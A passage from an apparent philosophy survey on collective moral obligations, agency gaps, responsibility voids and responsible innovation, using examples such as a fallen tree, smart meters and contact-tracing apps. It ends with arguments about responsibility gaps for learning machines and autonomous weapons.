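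Ruth's situation differs from this because she can see that two people could lift the tree. If Omar and Lena are certain to refuse but she doesn't know it, she ought to call out to them, since doing so takes almost no effort and might save a life. Björnsson could accept this as a duty that depends on her evidence. He objects to an objective duty, one that depends on how things actually are, which is the kind Collins's account is about. His objection therefore does little to weaken the practical advice, but it shows that the three strangers can fail to do something they could have done, even when Ruth had no effective way to bring it about.

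### The strangers are obliged together

Some philosophers conclude that the three strangers have an obligation to free the cyclist even before they organise. Bill Wringe defends the larger claim that some obligations fall on the world's whole population. Critics reply that the world's population is not an agent and so cannot have obligations. Wringe rejects this objection in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. On his view, an unorganised group can have an obligation addressed to its members, who are agents and can respond to it.

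In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020), he also answers the objection from "ought" implies "can". He argues that a common version of the objection depends on a formulation of the principle that does not suit groups. "They can lift the tree" may be true of Ruth, Omar and Lena together but not of any one of them, and it does not imply that there is a further agent called "they". If the principle requires only that whoever has the obligation can fulfil it, the three of them together satisfy it.

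Anne Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) also holds that individuals can have obligations jointly without being a unified agent. On Björnsson's version, which is the clearest about when such obligations exist, a group is obliged to do something if doing it is morally important and the group would reliably do it, in a normal way, provided its members cared as much as morality can demand of them. Ruth, Omar and Lena are obliged to free the stranger because at least two of them would take hold of the tree if they cared about his life as much as they should.

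On this account, the strangers' callousness no longer excuses them, because the obligation depends on how much they ought to care. The account also covers obligations not to do something. Björnsson imagines tired commuters on a small ferry that would capsize if many of them moved sideways in step. They plausibly have a duty not to capsize the ferry, but no passenger has a duty to coordinate with the others to prevent it from capsizing, because nobody is about to try to capsize it.

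Collins argues against all such views. She claims that anything that fulfils a duty, rather than merely doing what the duty requires, earns moral praise. It earns praise only if the psychological explanation of its conduct matches the moral justification for it, and Collins thinks there is such a match only where there has been a decision. So anything with duties must be able to make decisions, and she holds that a group can do this only if it has a decision-making procedure. Three strangers who have not yet spoken to each other have no such procedure, so on her view they have no duties as a group.

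Björnsson replies that people often fulfil duties without deciding to. In his example, a destitute woman sees that a stranger has left a wallet on the next seat, and she never considers keeping it. She fulfils her duty not to steal, but it would be strange to say that she decided not to. Collins could use a looser sense of "decision" that covers this case, but then it is unclear why a group would need a decision-making procedure. In Björnsson's beach example, one stranger starts towards a drowning swimmer and others follow, each coordinating with their neighbours until they form a human chain. They save the swimmer without ever committing to a way of making decisions.

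I think the reply succeeds against Collins's argument, but Björnsson accepts that a related argument may be stronger. Perhaps a group has an obligation only if the group itself can respond to the reasons for it, and its members responding individually may not be enough. He therefore allows that basic duties may belong only to unified agents, while groups such as the strangers have duties that derive from what morality demands of their members. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, likewise finds that the most promising accounts base group obligations on demands on individuals. This leaves much less disagreement with Collins, because both start from what Ruth, Omar and Lena individually owe.

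### From a joint obligation to what Ruth should do

A joint obligation still has to guide what individuals do. Schulz, in *Und was ist meine Rolle* ("And what is my role?"), points out that it is hard to get from a duty people have together to what each of them should contribute. Lifting the tree off the cyclist takes two of the three strangers, so there are three possible pairs. The duty to free the cyclist doesn't settle which pair should lift, and each stranger could reasonably say that the other two should do it.

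Schwenkenbecher answers that each of them should sometimes start by asking "What should we do?" and then work out their own part. This matters most when there are more helpers than the task needs. In the cyclist's case, all three should go to the tree, because a third pair of hands does no harm and he might die if each waits for the others to volunteer. If a third person would get in the way, whoever is furthest from the tree can stand back.

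The harder question is what Ruth should do if the others will not help. Aas's *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015) denies that she is excused merely because she reasonably believes that they will not do their part. This restriction is useful because, without it, three people who were each willing to help but reasonably pessimistic about the others could all stand by without doing anything wrong.

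But if Ruth has asked the other two and both have refused, she should run for help, even if it will probably come too late, rather than pull at a tree she cannot move. Yet the three together still ought to lift the tree. So what a group ought to do can seem to differ from what each member ought to do, given how the others will behave. Frank Jackson, Derek Parfit and Felix Pinkert have defended versions of this claim. Schwenkenbecher denies it, holding that joint obligations cannot diverge from the obligations of the individuals who share them.

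In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) identifies four general kinds of collective obligation and argues that they pass to members in different ways. If so, no single rule for finding Ruth's share will work in every case. But if the obligation required nothing of Ruth, Omar or Lena, it would be hard to see in what sense anyone had it.

Wringe (2025) also argues, in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, that people can appropriately feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, as long as they could have formed a group that would have prevented it. Years later, Ruth might well say "We should have lifted that tree", even if she had been the only one who tried. Wringe takes such regret as evidence that the group had an obligation. This evidence is weak because people also regret losses that involved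 no wrongdoing.

### He ought to be free, but it is nobody's obligation

Philosophers distinguish what ought to be, which is about a state of affairs, from what someone ought to do. John Broome makes a similar distinction between owned and unowned oughts. The ought in "Ruth ought to call for help" belongs to Ruth, but the ought in "the cyclist ought to be free", which doesn't specify who should free him, may belong to nobody.

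Southwood's *The Motivation Question* discusses a practical test for this distinction in connection with Broome's account of how people come to intend what they believe they ought to do. If Ruth believes that she herself ought to call for help but does not intend to, she is irrational in some way. If she believes only that the cyclist ought to be free, she can consistently not intend to free him, perhaps because she is reading about the accident from another country.

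Williams once held that no oughts are owned by particular agents. On that view, even "Ruth ought to call for help" means only that it ought to be the case that Ruth calls. He later rejected this and recognised a use of "ought" that relates an agent to an action. The change matters for the cyclist because "it ought to be that Ruth calls" does not by itself distinguish Ruth's duty to call from somebody else's duty to make her call.

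If there are unowned oughts, something can be morally amiss even when nobody is able to act. But an ought that belongs to nobody cannot guide anyone, and a critic may suspect that "the cyclist ought to be free" is just an emphatic way of saying it would be much better if he were. A defender can reply that the unowned ought explains the owned ones, so that Ruth ought to call the others over because the cyclist ought to be free.

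This reply establishes little, because the importance of the cyclist's life, which is Collins's explanation, would explain Ruth's duty equally well. The strangers can therefore decide what to do without settling whether unowned oughts exist. That question matters more to whether agency gaps can exist, because the ought in an agency gap has no owner. Anyone who thinks every moral ought belongs to someone must conclude that there are no agency gaps, only terrible situations that nobody can prevent.

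### Organised groups and the discursive dilemma

Suppose the cyclist survives and the three strangers set up a volunteer rescue team with rules, a van and a way of making decisions. On Collins's account, the team is now clearly a collective and can have duties of its own. But when its members disagree, it may be unclear what the team itself believes.

A woman calls the team from a hillside. The team's rule is that it must go out if and only if the caller is in danger and the team can reach her in time. The members have different information and vote as follows.

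| | Is the caller in danger? | Can the team reach her in time? | Must the team go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's view is consistent. Two of the three members think that the caller is in danger, and two think that the team can reach her, so the team's own rule requires it to go. Yet two of the three think that it must not go. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It differs from a moral dilemma because the problem is how to combine judgments rather than how to meet two obligations.

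If the team votes on the two premises and accepts what follows from them, it goes out although most members think it should not. If it votes only on the conclusion, it stays at home although a majority accepts each of the premises that together require it to go. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the reverse case, in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. A majority therefore rejects each ground, but a majority also favours a retrial.

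List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no cleverer method of voting will solve the problem in general. Suppose a team has to judge two propositions and their conjunction, and wants its method to meet four conditions:

1. It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual views.
2. It gives every member's view the same weight.
3. It settles each proposition only by what the members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
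4. It always produces a consistent and complete set of judgments for the group.

No method meets all four conditions. Voting on the premises violates the third, because the team's answer on whether to go no longer depends on what the members think about going. Letting Ruth decide everything violates the second.

Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgments consistent over time will sometimes have to hold views that most of its members reject. To that extent, it has a mind of its own. The team is just Ruth, Omar and Lena applying a rule that they chose and could change tomorrow, but this does not show that the team's judgment is really one of theirs. When they vote on the premises, the team judges that it must go, even though Omar and Lena judge that it must not.

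### Whether a group can have a dilemma of its own

A group can have an obligation that no member has. If a team must bring an injured climber down a cliff and this takes three people, the duty cannot belong to Ruth, one of its members, because she could not carry it out alone. Collins asks in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* whether the duties of such groups are identical to a collection of individual duties, and answers in *Group Duties* that they are not. She argues that each member has a *membership duty* to act within and because of her role, with the aim that the group does what it must. Ruth's membership duty might be to drive the van.

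By the same reasoning, a group can face a moral conflict that its members don't face. Suppose one volunteer promised on the team's behalf that it would stand by at a quarry on Saturday, and another promised a climbing club that the team would be at its cliff the same day. Both volunteers have since left. The team ought to keep each promise but can't keep both. Ruth, who promised nothing, only has to go where she is rostered, and she can do that. If real dilemmas exist, the team faces one that Ruth doesn't.

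Ruth's duties as a member require her only to act within her role. They do not require her to make the team keep both promises, so she does not face the team's conflict on a smaller scale. But somebody has to write the roster, and that person must choose which promise the team will break, which puts them in a position much like the team's. Particular people still have to work out what an organisation's obligation requires and carry it out.

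### Responsibility voids

In the case of the woman on the hillside, the team might vote only on the conclusion, stay at home and later learn that she has died. Omar voted against going because he reasonably believed the team could not reach her, and Lena because she reasonably believed the woman was safe. Ruth voted to go. The team had all the premises it needed and did not act on them, but it is hard to find a member at fault. Pettit calls such cases "the problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

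A *responsibility void* exists when an outcome results from what several people do and no one is responsible for it. Unlike an agency gap, it concerns responsibility after the event. Braham and Van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give a formal account of when an individual is responsible for an outcome. It has three conditions:

1. The person is an agent who can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
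2. What the person did contributed causally to the outcome. An action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the outcome.
3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. This means an alternative that would have made the person less likely to be among the causes.

Under these conditions, each of the callous strangers is responsible. If Ruth, Omar and Lena all stand and watch, Ruth's and Omar's inaction is together enough to leave the cyclist trapped, whatever Lena does. Ruth's inaction is a necessary part of that pair, so it is a cause, even though the cyclist would still have been trapped if she alone had tried to lift the tree. She could also have avoided contributing by taking hold of it, so she is responsible. The same reasoning applies to Omar and Lena.

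In a 2009 draft of the same paper, Braham and van Hees call Pettit's conclusion about "no hands" too quick. On their conditions, Omar's vote was a cause of the team's staying at home, and he could have voted the other way. His responsibility depends on whether anyone could reasonably have demanded that he do so, given what he believed. If he should have checked the map, he may be responsible. Deciding who is responsible therefore requires such facts about the members as well as the structure of the vote.

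A void can still occur when people do their best. Suppose that Lena has gone for help, and that Ruth and Omar could roll the tree off the cyclist if both pushed the same way. They cannot see or hear each other in the dark and the storm, and they have time for only one push. Ruth pushes to the left, Omar pushes to the right, and the cyclist dies. Both pushes contributed to the failure. But as far as either of them could know, pushing in the opposite direction was just as likely to fail, and not pushing was certain to fail. Neither had an option that was less likely to contribute to the death, so neither is responsible for it.

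This void is not an agency gap. Before the push, Ruth and Omar each had a duty to try, and both of them did.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, ask whether a group could choose a decision procedure that never produces voids. They find that avoiding voids can leave responsibility *fragmented*, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. For example, the rescue team might have to choose one of three sites for its base, with Ruth able to veto the quarry and Omar able to veto the harbour. If both use their vetoes and the base goes to the woods, Ruth is responsible for its not being at the quarry and Omar for its not being at the harbour.

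They show that, for a large class of situations, a procedure in which no one person dictates the outcome can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. A team that wants somebody to be responsible for every outcome must therefore either let one member dictate or accept that its members may be responsible for different parts of what it does. The result does not show how often voids occur, so it is no reason to expect one in a given case.

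### A procedure for finding who must act

Someone who suspects an agency gap can check the following, in order.

1. **Is there an individual who can do it?** What a person can do depends partly on the people around them. If Omar is already holding one end of the tree, Ruth can free the cyclist by taking the other.
2. **Is there an organised group that can do it in time?** Having a decision-making procedure is not enough. Björnsson points out that some parliamentary procedures take years, while strangers on a beach may agree on a rescue in moments.
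3. **Are there people who could form such a group, or coordinate without forming one?** If so, each of them has to take a first step, such as calling out, unless they know that it would be useless. The three strangers are in this position, so their case is not an agency gap.
4. **If not, does it still make sense to say that the thing ought to happen?** If it does, this is an agency gap. If every ought must have an owner, it is a very bad situation in which nobody is failing in a duty.

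The order matters because people can easily conclude that no one can act when those who could are just not organised. Collins sorts gaps in collective responsibility by type of group and type of responsibility, and finds many kinds of gap, but fewer than first appear.

The same checks apply to the two converging aircraft. Neither crew can keep the aircraft apart on its own. The airlines and the air traffic service are organised groups, but they cannot decide and act in the seconds before the aircraft are closest. The crews and the controller can talk to each other, but that would help only if some combination of manoeuvres could still keep the aircraft apart. If none could, and if unowned oughts exist, there is an agency gap during those seconds. There may have been no gap a year earlier, when the people who built the equipment and trained the crews could still have given the pilots another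 option.

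## Changing the options in advance through responsible innovation

Two crews on converging aircraft cannot invent a new manoeuvre in the last few seconds, but the engineers who designed their equipment might have been able to give them one years earlier. Marcus thought people have a duty to make such changes. Her principle is that people ought to act so that, whenever they ought to do each of two things, they can do both. This is a second-order obligation, an obligation to create conditions in which people can meet their other obligations.

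*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2011) uses her principle to argue that some moral dilemmas have engineering solutions. Electricity meters show how this could work.

### How a redesigned meter can remove a conflict

Suppose an electricity supplier ought to help households save energy and to respect their privacy. An old meter shows only a running total, so residents cannot tell which habits cost them most. A smart meter can record consumption every half hour and send the readings to the supplier, which can then charge less when demand is low and show residents where they could save. But the readings also reveal when residents get up, when they are out and when they go on holiday. With either meter, the supplier fails in one of these duties.

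The economist Timur Kuran calls this situation *moral overload*. In his definition, an agent must choose one option from an opportunity set, which contains every option that is physically and practically possible. Each of the agent's values sets a minimum that an option must reach. The options that reach every minimum form the moral opportunity set, and the agent is morally overloaded when that set is empty. The supplier's moral opportunity set is empty because the old meter saves too little energy and the smart meter reveals too much information.

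An engineer could add a third option, a meter that keeps the half-hourly readings inside the home, where the residents can see them on a display. It multiplies each reading by the price for that half hour and sends the supplier only the monthly bill. The network operator also needs to know how much power a street is using, but not which house is using it. The meters on the street can therefore add random numbers to their readings, chosen so that the random numbers sum to zero. If three houses use 2, 5 and 3 units and their meters add 40, −15 and −25, the operator receives 42, −10 and −22. None of these figures reveals what a house used, but they sum to 10, the correct total.

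With this design, the supplier can no longer look through the readings to settle a disputed bill or catch a customer who has tampered with the meter. Also, if one meter fails to report, the random numbers no longer cancel out. But if the supplier can manage without those abilities, it can now meet both duties.

### From an unmet duty to a duty to innovate

Van den Hoven and his co-authors generalise from such cases. Their argument has five steps:

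1. An agent in a dilemma leaves some duty unmet, even if they make a justified choice.
2. This moral residue gives people a reason to avoid dilemmas in future, and is the basis of Marcus's second-order obligation.
3. A dilemma depends partly on how the world is, so people can sometimes remove it by changing the world.
4. New technology can change the world in the right way, by adding an option that meets both duties.
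5. People who develop technology therefore ought to look for such options.

The second step is the weakest. The residue consists partly of guilt and regret, which can motivate people, but not always to innovate. Kuran describes several easier ways to feel better. Someone torn between a comfortable car and a less polluting train may persuade himself that the train is more comfortable because he can read on it. In that case he ends up doing the right thing, but people can also talk themselves out of a duty.

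The argument is better based on the unmet duty than on the guilt. If the supplier owes its customers privacy, it already has a reason to look for a way to provide it. This version of the argument should also appeal to people who deny that real dilemmas exist. McConnell would say that the supplier has only one all-things-considered duty, but he accepts that something of value may be lost when the supplier meets it. People have reason to prevent that loss.

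Van den Hoven and colleagues also state the second-order obligation formally, in two versions. O stands for what ought to be, M for what is possible, and → for "if ... then":

- BF1: O((OA and OB) → M(A and B))
- BF2: O(OA → MA)

BF1 is Marcus's principle. BF2 is the principle that if someone ought to do something, it ought to be possible for them to do it. The two are equivalent in standard deontic logic, although BF2 looks weaker. Replacing B with A turns BF1 into BF2. To derive BF1 from BF2, one combines OA and OB into O(A and B) and then applies BF2 to the combined act. The combining step is agglomeration, so anyone who follows Williams in rejecting it should use BF1.

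The three authors accept that nobody can be obliged to do what is logically impossible, but they think people can have obligations that are physically or economically impossible to meet with the technology of their time. In their example, new neighbours have invited you to a party and you feel obliged to go, but you also have to look after your baby and there is no babysitter. You can do both because you have a baby monitor, but an ancient Greek could not have.

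Let T be a technology without which A is impossible, and let □ again mean "necessarily". The argument for innovation is then:

1. O(OA → MA) (BF2)
2. □(MA → T) (A is possible only with T)
3. O(OA → T) (from 1 and 2, by closure)

So if A is obligatory, T ought to be available. But the second line is rarely true. You could take the baby to the party, or the neighbours could hold the party in the afternoon. When several changes would work, the principle requires only that one of them happens, and it may be a change in people's arrangements rather than a new device. People can also satisfy the principle by not taking on the obligation, for example by not making two promises they can't both keep.

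### Weighing, settling for enough, and trying harder

A new design takes time and may not work, so designers need other ways of handling conflicts between values. In slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel compares four approaches. His example is an algorithm that could be made more explainable at some cost to people's privacy. He scores three designs on both values and gives privacy more weight:

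| Design | Privacy (weight 3) | Explainability (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

A *calculative* approach picks the design with the highest total, which is A. But van de Poel warns that the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the measurement scale. Doubling the explainability scores to mark them out of ten, without changing the weights, makes the totals 19, 21 and 26, so C wins. Another method, maximin, picks the design whose worst score is highest, which is B, so each design is best on some method of calculation.

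Designers can avoid arbitrary numbers by using each value only to rank the designs, but then a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting applies, with values in place of voters. If there are at least three designs, no method of combining the rankings into an overall ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single value always determines the result. The rescue team had a similar problem when it tried to combine its members' judgments.

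*Satisficing* means accepting any design that is good enough on every value. Design B passes if the minimum is 3, but nothing passes if it is 4, and the designers are then morally overloaded. They can respond by *respecifying* the values, which means rethinking what each one requires. In 1987, for example, a United Nations commission responded to the conflict between economic growth and care for the environment by defining sustainable development as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Van den Hoven and his co-authors point out that such a value may still contain the old conflict. Respecification can also become an excuse for lowering standards. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that people who weaken a moral code just to avoid dilemmas put their own peace of mind before the interests the code protects.

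*Innovation* means looking for a fourth design that scores at least 4 on both values. With such a design, nobody has to decide how much privacy an explanation is worth, but it may not exist. *Being Concerned with Substances of Concern*, an article on products designed for reuse and recycling, describes conflicts between safety and sustainability that persist even when designers consider both from the earliest stages. It therefore makes sense to try innovation first and to weigh the values only if a conflict remains.

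### What the two kinds of contact-tracing app gave up

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments wanted smartphone apps that would trace infected people's contacts. The apps typically used Bluetooth to exchange short codes with nearby phones. In a centralized design, a user who tested positive sent the health authority the codes their phone had collected, and the authority's server worked out whom to warn. The authority could also use this information to piece together who had met whom.

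In a decentralised design, the infected user released only the codes that their own phone had sent out. Everyone else's phone downloaded those codes and compared them with the ones it had collected, so the list of contacts never left the phone. If there was a match, the phone alerted its owner.

*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2021) describes two supposed purposes for the data: to warn people who might be infected, and to inform researchers and authorities about the epidemic. Central storage could serve both, but it compromised privacy and left the data open to "function creep", the use of data for something other than its stated purpose. Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned centralised apps over privacy. Decentralised apps, which Apple and Google supported through updates to their operating systems, had notably better uptake in Europe.

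Ishmaev and colleagues conclude that the choice between health and privacy was a false dilemma. This is convincing for warnings, since the decentralised apps could warn people without a central record of their contacts. It is less convincing for research, because an authority cannot study contact data it never receives. The new design worked partly by narrowing the app's purpose, which is closer to respecification than to pure innovation.

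Higher uptake does not show that the apps prevented infections either. The three authors themselves say that a tool that complies with privacy law may still be disproportionate without evidence that it works. A developer's proposal does not remove a dilemma unless the option it describes actually exists.

### Responsible innovation by process and by result

Responsible innovation turns the search for such options into a deliberate practice. *Value-Sensitive Design of Potable Water Reuse* reports René von Schomberg's definition of it as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other stakeholders work together to make an innovation acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Writers on the subject commonly list four dimensions, which *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* explains:

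- **Anticipation** is working out an innovation's intended and unintended effects.
- **Reflexivity** is researchers' critical examination of their own values and beliefs.
- **Inclusion** is asking people in society what matters to them about the innovation.
- **Responsiveness** is being open and accountable, and changing course when necessary.

All four describe how people should innovate. On a rival account, innovation should be judged by whether its result serves the right values. Van den Hoven and his co-authors take this approach, saying that a new technology brings moral progress if it is an improvement with respect to every relevant value.

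The two accounts can conflict. A supplier might consult its customers for a year and then install meters that expose their routines, while an engineer who consults no one might design a meter that keeps them private. The engineer's result is better, but without talking to customers, an engineer could easily overlook needs such as a display that a blind resident can use. A good process is therefore valuable mainly because it makes a good result more likely.

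*Value-sensitive design* is a method that combines the two. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* describes its three parts, which designers repeat throughout the work. In the conceptual part, they identify who is affected and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, they study or consult those people. In the technical part, they adjust the design to support the values and, if possible, to resolve conflicts between them. *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* (Taebi, 2021) uses the example of airport body scanners, which involve security, privacy and safety. A scanner that shows staff a generic outline of a person, with suspicious areas marked, protects privacy better than one that shows an image of the passenger's body.

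The method's founders supplied a starting list of values, including privacy, autonomy, trust and environmental sustainability. But *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that the method is not tied to any ethical theory. This makes it hard to distinguish the values designers ought to respect from what users prefer. If most customers say they don't mind who sees their meter readings, the supplier cannot use the method alone to work out what it owes to the few who are hiding from a violent former partner.

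### Who has to innovate

The O at the front of BF1 and BF2 does not specify whose obligation it is. Van den Hoven and his co-authors call it partly a collective responsibility, but they also think engineers and others who develop technology have a duty to make sure people can do what they ought to do. Whether a particular engineer has this duty depends on what she is able to do.

Van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that to have forward-looking responsibility for a result, a person must know at least one workable process that would bring it about. She must also be able to monitor that process and step in so that it succeeds in normal circumstances. The director of a bus company can be responsible for passengers' safety because she can hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, even though she can't prevent every accident. By this standard, an engineer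 can be responsible for a private smart meter if she knows how to build one and can get it into production.

Often an engineer knows how to build a safer design, but her employer won't pay for it. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) recommends that teams come up with several designs before committing to one, so that they can look for a less harmful design that is just as profitable. This advice is useful when such a design exists. When the safer design costs more, managers make the decision and bear much of the responsibility for it.

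In the harder case, nobody yet knows a workable process. Van de Poel and Sand think people can take responsibility for something they do not yet control if they reasonably believe they can gain control of it. Their example is a woman worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't lower the speed limit, so nobody could reasonably tell her that safe roads are her responsibility. But she can take on that responsibility and then organise her neighbours or stand for the city council.

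Taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy but not required. Van de Poel and Sand suggest it may become obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, how far the person has or could acquire a unique ability to solve it, and how closely they are connected to it. An engineer whose earlier meter exposed people's routines could therefore have a duty to look for a better design, while an engineer in another industry would not.

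An agency gap can recur at this level. Suppose people ought to be able to meet two duties, but nobody knows how to make this possible or could do anything to find out. Then no one can bear the second-order obligation either. "Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" allows for this, because it says that the second-order "ought" does not imply "can". If no one is able to act on the second-order "ought", it is only an ideal.

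Such cases are probably rarer than they look, for the same reason that the three strangers by the fallen tree were not in an agency gap. Somebody can usually take a first step, such as paying for research or reporting a fault, but they have to take it in time. Ishmaev and his co-authors give the example of governments that had cut their health budgets, which made dilemmas more likely once the pandemic began.

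### New options can bring new conflicts

A technology can remove one dilemma and create another. Nuclear power provides reliable energy with lower greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves future generations with waste that must be stored for thousands of years. Prenatal tests give parents a new choice between continuing a pregnancy and preventing a child's suffering. Van den Hoven and his co-authors raise both examples themselves and wonder whether developing a technology like prenatal testing satisfies Marcus's principle.

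*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes how new options change people's moral beliefs. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, so doctors could preserve organs that they would previously have lost. People then had to decide whether this was permissible, and the debate led to a new definition of death.

New options also take away excuses, so a technology that makes it possible to meet more duties can leave people with more duties to meet. Someone with a car can go to one friend's birthday party and another friend's retirement party on the same evening, so he can no longer say that attending both is impossible and may feel obliged to do so. Similarly, the baby monitor lets you attend your neighbours' party, but the baby is then no longer a good reason to stay at home.

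One reply is that innovation can continue, and engineers are working on reactors and fuel cycles that would reduce the burden on future generations. Van de Poel, Taebi and de Wildt say in *Accounting for Values in the Development and Design of New Nuclear Reactors* that new reactor designs often come from a concern with specific values, but that the ethical issues may change over time. A design that resolves a current conflict may therefore not prevent later ones.

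The other reply is to count only some innovations as progress. Van den Hoven and his co-authors confidently call an innovation moral progress if it is better on every relevant value. This is a safe standard, but very few innovations meet it. Even the private smart meter fails if the supplier's ability to detect tampering counts as relevant. A weaker standard would allow some losses, but then someone has to decide whether the gains justify them, and innovation was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. The objection shows that innovation cannot fully replace weighing values against each other, though it does not show that people should stop innovating.

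### Too early to know, too late to change

TU Delft's *Relevance of Design for Values* summarises a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980 for anyone who tries to steer technology. Early in a technology's development, people know little about its unintended effects, and by the time they know more, changing the technology has become very expensive or impossible. For example, an energy supplier might not realise how much half-hourly readings reveal about a household until it has put meters in a million homes.

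This problem is a matter of degree. If it always held in full, nobody could meet the second-order obligation, because nobody would have the knowledge and the power at the same time. But engineers can know that a device that records what people do at home will raise privacy questions, even if they can't predict all its effects. They can also make later changes easier, for example by building meters that accept software updates. Some governments dropped their contact-tracing apps within months, although an app is much easier to abandon than a nuclear power station.

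Another reply is to bring moral questions into development itself. Constructive technology assessment does this by addressing the developers and not only the government.

Recent research suggests that part of the difficulty is that designers neglect questions about values and harms that they could ask early, without being able to predict the future. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) reports that designers of AI products rarely discuss values explicitly when they are thinking up a concept. They are most willing to question their assumptions at that stage, but they also have the fewest tools to help them. By the time they consider possible harms, changes have become costly.

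Collingridge's problem therefore does not defeat the case for responsible innovation, but it means that the people who release a technology must keep checking its effects and retain enough control to change it.

### Whether people lose something when moral struggle disappears

Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, asks whether people would lose something valuable if technology removed most moral conflicts and they struggled less with hard choices. She imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where devices, drugs and carefully designed surroundings make it easy to do the right thing. Street lighting calms potential fights, for example, and a drug helps people feel compassion for large numbers of disaster victims.

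Frank considers four ways in which struggle might contribute to moral progress. Guilt may lead people to reflect on their habits. Distress may make them act, as when nurses become whistleblowers. Hard problems may inspire new solutions, such as nonviolent resistance. And struggling with a choice may stop people from becoming complacent. Van den Hoven and his co-authors describe moral residue as a motor of innovation, which makes this worry more pressing. If innovation eliminated the residue, it would also eliminate one of the reasons to innovate.

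Frank replies that a perfect world would need no further progress, but she admits that expecting one is too optimistic. Her better reply is that progress can happen without struggle. If technology handled routine matters, a doctor would have more energy for a difficult decision, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. Struggle also does not reliably produce progress. Frank cites evidence that moral distress can make nurses numb to ethical problems or make them consider leaving the profession.

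She also discusses a Kantian objection that an action has no moral worth if a device prompts it and the person does not act from duty. She suggests that people could choose to use such devices out of respect for their duties. In any case, the objection applies to technologies that influence people's motives, not to ones that only give them a better option. The private smart meter, for example, does not make the supplier care about privacy, and the supplier still has to decide to install it.

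Frank assumes throughout that the technologies get morality right. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The designers in the study used AI tools to develop ideas for other AI systems, and often found it hard to separate their own values from the assumptions built into the tools. One wanted to design an AI that valued human creativity, then realised that ChatGPT's assumptions about creativity were shaping the ideas. Designers who rely on such tools to find a way out of a moral conflict may end up with a solution that reflects values they did not choose.

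## Deciding whether a machine may make the choice

A hospital that buys enough ventilators before an epidemic spares its doctors from choosing between patients. Suppose a hospital did not buy enough and has one ventilator left for Nora, who is 50, and Paul, who is 80. Each will die without it. A doctor could choose between them, or the hospital could leave the choice to a program that has learned from thousands of past cases which patients tend to survive.

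The program may well choose better than an exhausted doctor. But if it gives the ventilator to Nora, Paul's family may want someone to answer for his death and find only people who built, bought or switched on a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether anything important is missing in such a case and, if so, what it is.

### Matthias's argument about machines that learn

Andreas Matthias gave the original version of the worry in 2004. One of his examples, which Da Silva quotes, is a system that learns to detect lung cancer in microscope images. Its makers take great care that it rarely misses a cancer but less care over false alarms, which can cost healthy people money and cause them great distress. Matthias's argument about such a false alarm runs roughly as follows:

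1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of an ordinary machine can do this, because they determine how it works.
3. A learning machine changes with experience, so its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
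6. So nobody is responsible for the false alarm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

Matthias's argument depends on how much people must be able to predict to be responsible for a harm. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, denies that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators. If the makers know that their system raises a false alarm for one healthy person in fifty, they can predict that some people will get one, though not who. They can decide whether that rate is acceptable and recommend a second test for everyone the system flags. Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm.

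### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow's argument, from 2007, concerns weapons that select their own targets:

1. A state fights justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes in war.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, neither its developers nor the soldiers who deploy it are fully responsible for the choice.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
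4. So a state that uses such weapons does not fight justly, and it should not use them.

Matthias's argument allows a society to accept the responsibility gap for the sake of what the machines can do. Sparrow's argument rules this out, because he makes responsibility a condition of acting justly. Someone who applied the same condition to medicine would have to reject the ventilator program even if it saved more patients than the doctors did.

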